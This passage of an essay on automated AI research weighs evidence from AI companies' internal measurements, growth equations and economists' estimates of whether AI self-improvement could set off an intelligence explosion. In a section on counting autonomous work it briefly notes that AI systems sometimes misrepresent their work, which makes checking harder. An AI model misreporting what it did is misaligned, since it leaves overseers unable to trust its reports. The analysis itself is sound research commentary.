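The most impressive results come from tasks with a fixed goal and a score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the result doesn't imply a 52-fold saving on a real training run. The comparison between models is more informative and shows the kind of gain from sheer effort that Yudkowsky expected.

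Anthropic also gave agents a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

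Models have also become good at repeating research that people have already done. In the CORE-Bench test, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the paper's results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Here too, the model is working toward a known result, because the paper states it.

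Research that starts without a set question or a score is harder to test. Chan and colleagues describe an early proof of concept in which an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually set a lower bar than the main conference, and one accepted paper is too little evidence to judge how often such a system produces something worth reading.

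Agents do best on scored tasks largely because of feedback. When a task has a score, an agent can try something, see whether the score improved, and try again hundreds of times, so repeated attempts can make up for a lack of insight. An open question has no score, so the agent must decide for itself what would count as an answer and whether it has found one. The same difference affects how companies train their models. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models making many attempts and learning from quick, checkable results, so it's not surprising that models do best on that kind of work.

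A model can also pass a test without doing the job well. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. Yet Whitfill, Wu and colleagues reported in March 2026 that many of the passing changes were not good enough to merge into the project, a finding Chan and colleagues cite as a reason for caution about benchmarks. Maintainers care whether code is clear and fits the rest of the project, which the tests do not check.

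Anthropic compared its agents' results on a problem with a clear score to what two people achieved in about a week. That is good evidence that agents can outperform a pair of researchers on such a problem, but much weaker evidence that they could match the best results of a whole field.

Anthropic has also tried to test judgement directly. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. They showed Claude only what came before the detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice as better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

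The test favors the models because it uses moments at which the researcher went wrong. Anthropic therefore ran it again on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This second result is in a footnote and deserves more attention. How often models would win on ordinary decisions depends on how often researchers take wrong turns, which neither set of moments shows. The test does show that later models choose better than earlier ones on the same decisions.

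### What the companies' counting leaves out

AI's share of research work depends on the total amount of work done, which AI itself changes. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. No company would have spent four years of an engineer's time on it. The fixes are useful, but it would be absurd to count them as four years of research labour, and including them in AI's share of the work raises that share without taking any work away from people. A reader of Redwood Research's blog made the point more generally, writing that "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how having AI changes which work a company does.

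Staff estimates have a similar weakness. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The poll tried to hold the work constant by asking only about projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic still believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, a Redwood Research post, doubts that anyone had measured the gain credibly.

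Counts of autonomous tasks can also leave out the time people spend checking the results. If a model finishes a task alone in ten minutes and a researcher then spends an hour checking the result, the task may count as autonomous even though the researcher spent more time on it than the model did. Anthropic now finds that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Checking is likely to take longest on open-ended research, because there is no test to run and AI systems sometimes misrepresent their work.

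Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on its most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded. In one clearly useful session, an engineer pointed Claude at a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found and fixed the problem in two hours instead of the usual two or three days. It is harder to know whether the copy's judgments are as reliable for sessions that nobody wrote up. Outsiders can do little to check any of this because company reporting is "incomplete and uneven", as Chan and colleagues put it.

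### Where the companies stand in late 2026

At the leading companies, people now only weakly dominate programming, and some of it has moved past that stage. The models do the same kind of work as the engineers, at about the same quality but in much greater volume. People still strongly dominate research as a whole. They choose the problems and decide which results to believe, and Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short in judging which goals to pursue. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected this order because they thought engineering tasks would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

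Like Hyperdimensional, Anthropic holds that most progress in AI comes from routine, incremental work, which makes this division less reassuring. If so, AI could drive most of the progress without good research taste, and Yudkowsky's scale would put too much weight on creativity. The scale also does not separate having ideas from testing them, but an AI that only runs a company's experiments can still speed up its research as a whole. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI help with about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, though much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers.

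Neither I. J. Good's machine nor the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by 2028 would need help with ideas. Anthropic's next-step test is the more relevant evidence for both, because a researcher working alone has to keep choosing good next steps. The models' choices usually lost to strong human decisions, so companies could not yet rely on them to match a good researcher's judgement. However, the scores were rising, and the newest model in the published results dates from April 2026.

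Forecasts of when AI will overtake the programmers depend heavily on which measurement the forecaster extends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028. Todd's extrapolation rests on a short run of data from one company, and AI's ability to finish tasks is easier to extrapolate than its ability to decide which task to start. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by repeating its next-step test on a random sample of its researchers' decisions, with people as the judges. If Claude won half of those comparisons, it would have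 matched the researchers at choosing next steps, a part of the job that the other measurements mostly miss.

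## When the loop accelerates and when it fades

An AI company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down if easy discoveries ran out faster than its AI researchers improved. Both takeoff scenarios therefore depend on each improvement adding more research ability than it takes to find the next one. Yudkowsky explained this threshold in 2008 with a story about a nuclear reactor. Economists have since turned it into an equation and estimated its terms, and their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

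### Fermi's reactor

Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky retold the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, because each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and grows if k is above 1.

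Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, his team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the final pull of twelve inches, it kept climbing. Fermi ran the reactor for 28 minutes with k at 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky emphasized how close this was to a k of 0.9994, at which the reaction would have died out.

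Yudkowsky called the analogy between a reactor and self-improving AI inexact. A reactor repeats the same event, but an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and nobody has a common unit for counting discoveries. He still thought that someone looking from far enough away could ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was. A commenter pointed out that Fermi could work out from his theory which layer mattered, whereas Yudkowsky had no such theory of AI.

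Whether a process grows depends on k, but its speed also depends on how long each generation takes. At a k of 1.0006, just above the threshold, a reaction takes about 1,150 generations of neutrons to double. The reaction in the reactor doubled in two minutes because it went through roughly ten generations per second. If each generation took three months, as a large training run can, doubling would take nearly 300 years at the same k.

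### "Peter out" or "go FOOM"

A week after the reactor essay, Yudkowsky restated the argument with two equations. If an improver never changes, its results accumulate at a steady rate, so y = mt, where y is ability, t is time and m is a constant. This is like owning a bond and spending the interest. If the improver improves itself, its rate of progress is proportional to its current ability, so dy/dt = my. This is like reinvesting the interest, and it produces exponential growth.

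Yudkowsky didn't think AI would stop at exponential growth. Human knowledge had already grown roughly exponentially with unchanging brains, so he thought it would be odd if progress followed the same curve once improving computers did the research. In an AI, better designs would lead to better thinking, which would lead to still better designs. He argued that this feedback loop should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. The LessWrong wiki's summary of his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* rates the likelihood of anything like human-scale progress as "unbelievably low".

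Readers objected at once. One noted that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast takeoffs from slow ones. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had also said nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, and asked how he could then rule out a slow one. Yudkowsky answered that the timescales people can follow are a small part of all possible timescales, just as livable temperatures are a small part of the temperatures in the universe, so a process that has no reason to match the human timescale will probably fall outside it.

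The same reader replied that AI does have a reason to match it at first, because people do the early work on the AI and build the parts it runs on. This reply applies more strongly to automated AI research than to a seed AI, because people and models at AI companies already share the work, so the process starts at a human pace.

Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more useful form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his formula, the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Yudkowsky's constant m had treated the difficulty of the problem as a single fixed number. Suppose an AI does all the work on itself, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence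 grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence improves by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

Settling the matter with the formula requires evidence about how recalcitrance changes. Yudkowsky had asked for such evidence in a 2013 paper on the microeconomics of an intelligence explosion. He wanted to know the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms. He discussed human evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs, and found that people interpreted the same history differently. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns, so that historical evidence could contradict it.

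### The growth equation

Economists already had a curve of this kind. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of how research drives technological progress, and Chan and colleagues apply a version of it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's to reach the same performance, A has tripled. E is the amount of research labour. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ (lambda). Jones assumed that λ was at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

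Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

This looks much like Bostrom's formula, with research effort on top and difficulty underneath. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If they stopped hiring, difficulty would keep rising and growth would slow. Chip design, agriculture and drug development have needed far more research labour over time to sustain the same rate of progress.

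Under full automation, better software also means more research labour. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If A measures how efficiently a model uses compute when it runs, doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If A measures how efficiently training uses compute, doubling A gives the company smarter researchers instead of more of them. They assume this helps research as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable. In both cases E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β).

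Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because further progress is harder. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Averages from historical data give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and the added difficulty divides it by 2.01, a net gain of 31%. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long. If one doubling took 100 days, the next three would take 76, 58 and 44. After about eight and a half doublings, with software about 360 times better, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

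The λ in this example is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output. Hopefully, the data pin down r, the ratio of λ to β, better than they pin down either number. The value of r shows whether growth accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. If λ were 0.5 with the same r, each would take 91% as long.

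Much also depends on how far r is above 1. The table shows what the equation implies for different values of r if β is exactly 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | How much software must improve before progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | Never happens, because progress slows |
| 1 | 100% | Never happens, because the pace stays the same |
| 1.05 | 97% | 100 billion billion times |
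| 1.2 | 87% | 100,000 times |
| 1.4 | 76% | About 300 times |
| 1.9 | 54% | About 13 times |

At an r of 1.05, software would almost certainly reach its limits long before progress became ten times faster. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought build such limits into their model, in which the returns to research get worse as software approaches the best achievable. Chan and colleagues also say that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

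### Estimating r from the past

The values of λ and β in the worked example come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. They studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. For each field, they took an estimate of how fast software had become more efficient and used publication records to estimate how fast research effort had grown.

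Their central estimates for the three fields ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest, but the uncertainty was large. The range they considered 90% likely for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, so even its low end was just above the threshold. For the other two fields, the ranges were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those fields fit both acceleration and decline.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. This change in measure lowered r from well above 1 to about 0.96, just below the threshold, even before any allowance for a fixed stock of chips.

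The estimates have several known errors, some of which may make them too high and others too low. They may be too high because they come from years when companies were adding compute very quickly, so some gains credited to software may have needed the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. The estimates may be too low because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, including better tools for the finished model. They also treat a smarter researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, which may undervalue intelligence.

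Counting researchers from publication records also introduces errors. Language models rely on residual connections, which came from work on computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible for the progress. A broader count would include people who contributed nothing. Ho and Whitfill suspect that counting academic research properly would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at companies.

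The equation may also fail when companies need it most, because economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and automation could multiply research labour many times over within a few years. It sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that infinitely many would make infinite progress immediately. But experiments take time, and some discoveries have to wait for others. The equation also leaves out compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got opposite answers about whether extra labour can replace compute, depending on how they set up the calculation.

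I can conclude little from these estimates except that r is probably near or above 1. Given these estimates, we shouldn't be confident that it is above 1 or that it is below 1.

### Whether today's AI has reached the threshold

Estimates of r describe what would happen after AI had taken over all research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

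Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research yields better algorithms. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

Two of the three links have rough estimates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips used for research, so the return to research is about 1. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Historically, an improvement of about 15% in algorithms has raised the score by one point. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

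Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out to roughly 9% per point, and reaching 15% per point would have required about a tenfold gain. Even 9% is probably too high, because staff may overestimate their gains and because research needs chips as well as people.

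The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year. Ho's newer estimate, which covers every stage of building a model, is tenfold. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, below Anthropic's 9%. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a doubling over 16 points would be about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, which could narrow this range.

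An average over 16 points also hides any trend. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the gain per point has probably been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

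Crossing this threshold might not lead to a lasting explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Because AI does best where results are cheap to check, they expect it to help more with making existing models run faster than with designing new networks. Acceleration might also be limited to "narrow" abilities such as optimizing code, while AI improved much more slowly at other work.

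Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, discuss it in a note published by METR (2026). They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why progress would not become infinite

If the first doubling takes 100 days and each one after that takes 76% as long as the one before, all the later doublings together take about 320 days. In the equation, software quality therefore reaches infinity after about 420 days. Nobody working on these models seems to expect that, but it leads people to picture an explosion as a curve that suddenly turns vertical.

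The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this vertical curve is harder to get than the equation suggests. The equation treats progress as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped find the next. Real improvement comes in rounds, each lasting what Ord calls a "generation time". If this time has a minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total stays finite.

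Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink toward zero length fast enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that design faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the second, third and fourth doublings take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

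Progress can still accelerate dramatically without this. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its ability would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Ord thinks this is the more likely kind of explosion. He sketches one in which progress begins at a human pace and speeds up as AI shortens each round. Because a training run or an experiment takes a certain minimum time, rounds eventually can't get any shorter. Growth then settles into a new, much faster exponential, and levels off when AI approaches some limit.

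Ord also shows that measurements taken along the way can't prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the returns at every later level of ability. High returns later can make up for low returns now. He treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how the elasticity is changing and how far companies can shorten their rounds. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

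The choice of measure can mislead too. Ord gives the example of METR's time horizon, which could in principle become infinite if a model were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it were still poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His paper supports a weaker conclusion, that growth to infinity is unlikely, and he warns in it that slower kinds of growth could still be dangerous. If automation made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

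### How narrow the keyhole is

The equations support part of Yudkowsky's argument. Under full automation, progress keeps a steady pace only if r is exactly 1, and there is no reason why it should be. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, and the effect compounds.

But the effect can compound very slowly. Suppose that β is 1 and software improves a thousandfold after full automation. If r is 1.1, progress ends up twice as fast as it began, and if r is 0.9, half as fast. Any r between those values would produce fairly steady progress over that improvement, so the keyhole is a range rather than a single point. The estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's figures falls within it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are above it, but they imply very different outcomes. Over the same improvement, progress becomes four times as fast if r is 1.2 and about 500 times as fast if r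 is 1.9.

If r is below 1, software keeps improving at a falling rate, and automation could raise that rate a great deal first. Suppose that a company's research labour suddenly grows a thousandfold, λ is 0.5 and r is 0.8. Under the equation, progress jumps to about thirty times its old pace and falls to half that faster pace only after software has improved about 250-fold. The equation surely exaggerates the jump, since it leaves out chips and assumes that any number of researchers can work in parallel. But even a much smaller jump would produce as much progress before it wore off as years of research at the old pace.

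The loop is also unlikely to cross the threshold all at once. Fermi could raise k from below 1 to above it with one pull of a rod, and Yudkowsky expected a similarly sudden change when a seed AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do. At a company, models take over research one task at a time, so the loop should strengthen gradually, perhaps with setbacks when a hard task remains, and then weaken as software nears its limits.

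A company could cross the threshold without noticing. With β at 1, five doublings of software quality would make progress 19% faster if r were 1.05 and 16% slower if r were 0.95. Current estimates of annual algorithmic improvement range from threefold to tenfold, so nobody could reliably tell those two cases apart.

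## Whether computing power holds the loop back

Automated AI research needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments that test their ideas. The leading companies already have enough chips to run an enormous number of researchers. One of the main disagreements about a software-only intelligence explosion is whether they also have enough for the experiments. The simple form of the growth equation leaves out this possible limit.

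In 2002, Yudkowsky considered hardware the easy part of building AI. He accepted that a human brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the time, but he counted the ability to absorb new hardware among an AI's advantages over people. Our ancestors' prefrontal cortex took about five million years to grow sixfold relative to that of other primates. A computer that doubles in power every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years, and a project with a promising result could skip the wait by buying or renting hundreds of times more computing power. He thought that intelligence was "more software than hardware" and that projects lacked the right design. AI companies have instead bought the chips first, because training neural networks takes so much compute, and now hope the resulting models will supply the missing insight.

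### How many researchers fit on the chips

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that language models can generate. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000, they estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers.

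The number of tokens in a researcher's day is very uncertain, so the estimate covers values ten times higher and lower. At 5 million tokens per day, the workforce shrinks to 2 million, and at 50,000 it grows to 200 million. Even 2 million is hundreds of times as many researchers as the leading companies employ.

The calculation generously assumes that every chip that runs models is used for research and none for customers. If OpenAI set aside only 1% of that capacity for research, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers, still a huge research staff. The calculation also assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. The 500,000 tokens are what current models write in a day, and a model that did a top researcher's work might need to think for much longer.

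Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains even at the current pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, without any new chips. The number of US researchers took seventy years to grow that much.

A headcount doesn't measure how good the researchers are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that if researchers are interchangeable, then some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already perform, much as population growth adds workers. Capability gains let AI perform new tasks. If AI progress consisted only of efficiency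 gains, the tasks AI could not do would eventually hold up everything else, however many copies the company ran.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a day, and that testing an idea takes one day of a researcher's time and one experiment. The company tests 1,000 ideas a day. If it adds a million AI researchers, it still tests 1,000 ideas a day, because it has chips for only 1,000 experiments. Economists call labour and compute "complements" in this case. Suppose instead that a researcher can also settle an idea without an experiment, by thinking about it for ten days. The original 1,000 researchers keep running experiments, which is quicker, and still settle 1,000 ideas a day. The extra million researchers settle another 100,000 a day by thinking. Here labour and compute are "substitutes".

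Real research lies somewhere between these cases. Economists describe the position with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The standard formula for the speed of research, when labour and compute count equally, is:

speed = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C and L are compute and labour as multiples of today's amounts. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table shows how the speed of research changes if a company adds labour but no chips.

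| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 110 times | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | No maximum |
| 2 | 270 times | 250,000 times | No maximum |

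An r above 1 is enough for a software-only explosion only if σ is also above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of the research effort must be above 1. With equal shares, an r of 1.9, the highest of the central estimates from past data, gives only 0.95. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits the pace of progress, whatever r is. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. In that case, human researchers could set one off without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

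### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. For each one they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the rental price of chips, and how much compute went to research. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies can easily replace thinking with experiments, they should have bought much more compute per employee as a result.

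The baseline model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of chips. As a company's largest models grow, an experiment that resembles them needs more compute. If the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, so does an experiment one-hundredth its size. The price of compute was falling, but the price of such a "frontier experiment" was rising faster than wages. Yet companies put a growing share of their research money into compute, as they would if they needed both researchers and frontier experiments. This model gives a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at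 which extra labour is worth nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help in this model, because they make the largest training runs and the experiments cheaper in the same proportion.

The data for the frontier-experiments model are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they took a news report's figure that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. A fixed ratio assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, but the model is supposed to be estimated from changes in that number. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

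They also repeated both calculations with different subsets of the data and different measures. The frontier-experiments estimate stayed near or below zero, except in one version that gave 0.13. The baseline estimate usually stayed well above 1, at 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 1.49 for the years since 2020, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar in all cases, but an estimate below 1 points to complements, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to settle the matter.

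The better data therefore support the view that computing power and research labor are substitutes, while the more realistic model of research supports the view that they are complements. Whether the frontier-experiments model is right depends on how much a company can learn from experiments far smaller than its largest models.

### Getting more out of each chip

Arguments that compute will block an explosion usually rely on evidence from other industries. Epoch AI, for example, has cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in American manufacturing. If that figure applied to AI research, software progress could never exceed about six times its current speed. Estimates from across the economy imply maximums between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

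In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that these figures are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also tend to cover short periods. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because industries need time to reorganize around a new mix of workers and machines. Fast-thinking AIs could reorganize research in days or weeks. The figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one.

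Davidson also thinks that a company could run many more useful experiments on the same chips. Good researchers can design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and test ideas on smaller models. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Davidson answers that the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

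This answer is good evidence against the strictest version of the frontier-experiments model. But total compute grew throughout those ten years, and small and medium-sized experiments became more plentiful as a result, so this history can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Some evidence also suggests that small experiments miss the most valuable ideas. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from those years in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. A company that had tested these ideas only on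 small models would have underrated them.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that such findings can support arguments for or against a software-only explosion. If new algorithms become useful because compute has reached a new scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose an important source of progress. But the largest companies now have far more compute than anyone had a few years ago, and they may not yet have found all the algorithms that work well at that scale.

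DeepSeek is a recent example of progress with few chips. Export controls limited its access to the best hardware, and the final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes the difference to DeepSeek's algorithms, but adds that the most useful ones work best at scale. The example therefore shows that a company can train a comparable model with much less compute than its rivals, but not that it could have found those algorithms with little compute.

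Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly matter at the beginning of an explosion but could matter a great deal later. With 1,000 times the labour, research would be 10 to 32 times as fast as today, which is rapid in either case. With a million times the labour, it would be 24 to 1,000 times as fast. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements will multiply the effective compute behind AI training by at least 100,000 within a year, without new hardware. That is a much higher probability than the manufacturing figures would suggest, but he still considers an explosion of that size less likely than not.

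### Training time, data and parallel work

Even if compute didn't limit the number of experiments, a company would still have to wait for some of them to finish. Training runs had been getting longer, which was one reason the largest runs used about 4.5 times as much compute each year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) said that runs would probably stop getting longer and might even get shorter, because algorithms were improving so quickly.

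Shortening training runs makes sense because a long run locks in the software that existed when it began. Suppose that software now triples in efficiency each year, and that automated research makes this progress ten times faster. Efficiency would then triple about every five weeks. A company that cut its training run from three months to one would use a third as much compute, but it could make up the loss by starting five weeks later with better software. Chan and colleagues list shorter runs as an option alongside further training of an existing model, and say it is unclear how far either can go.

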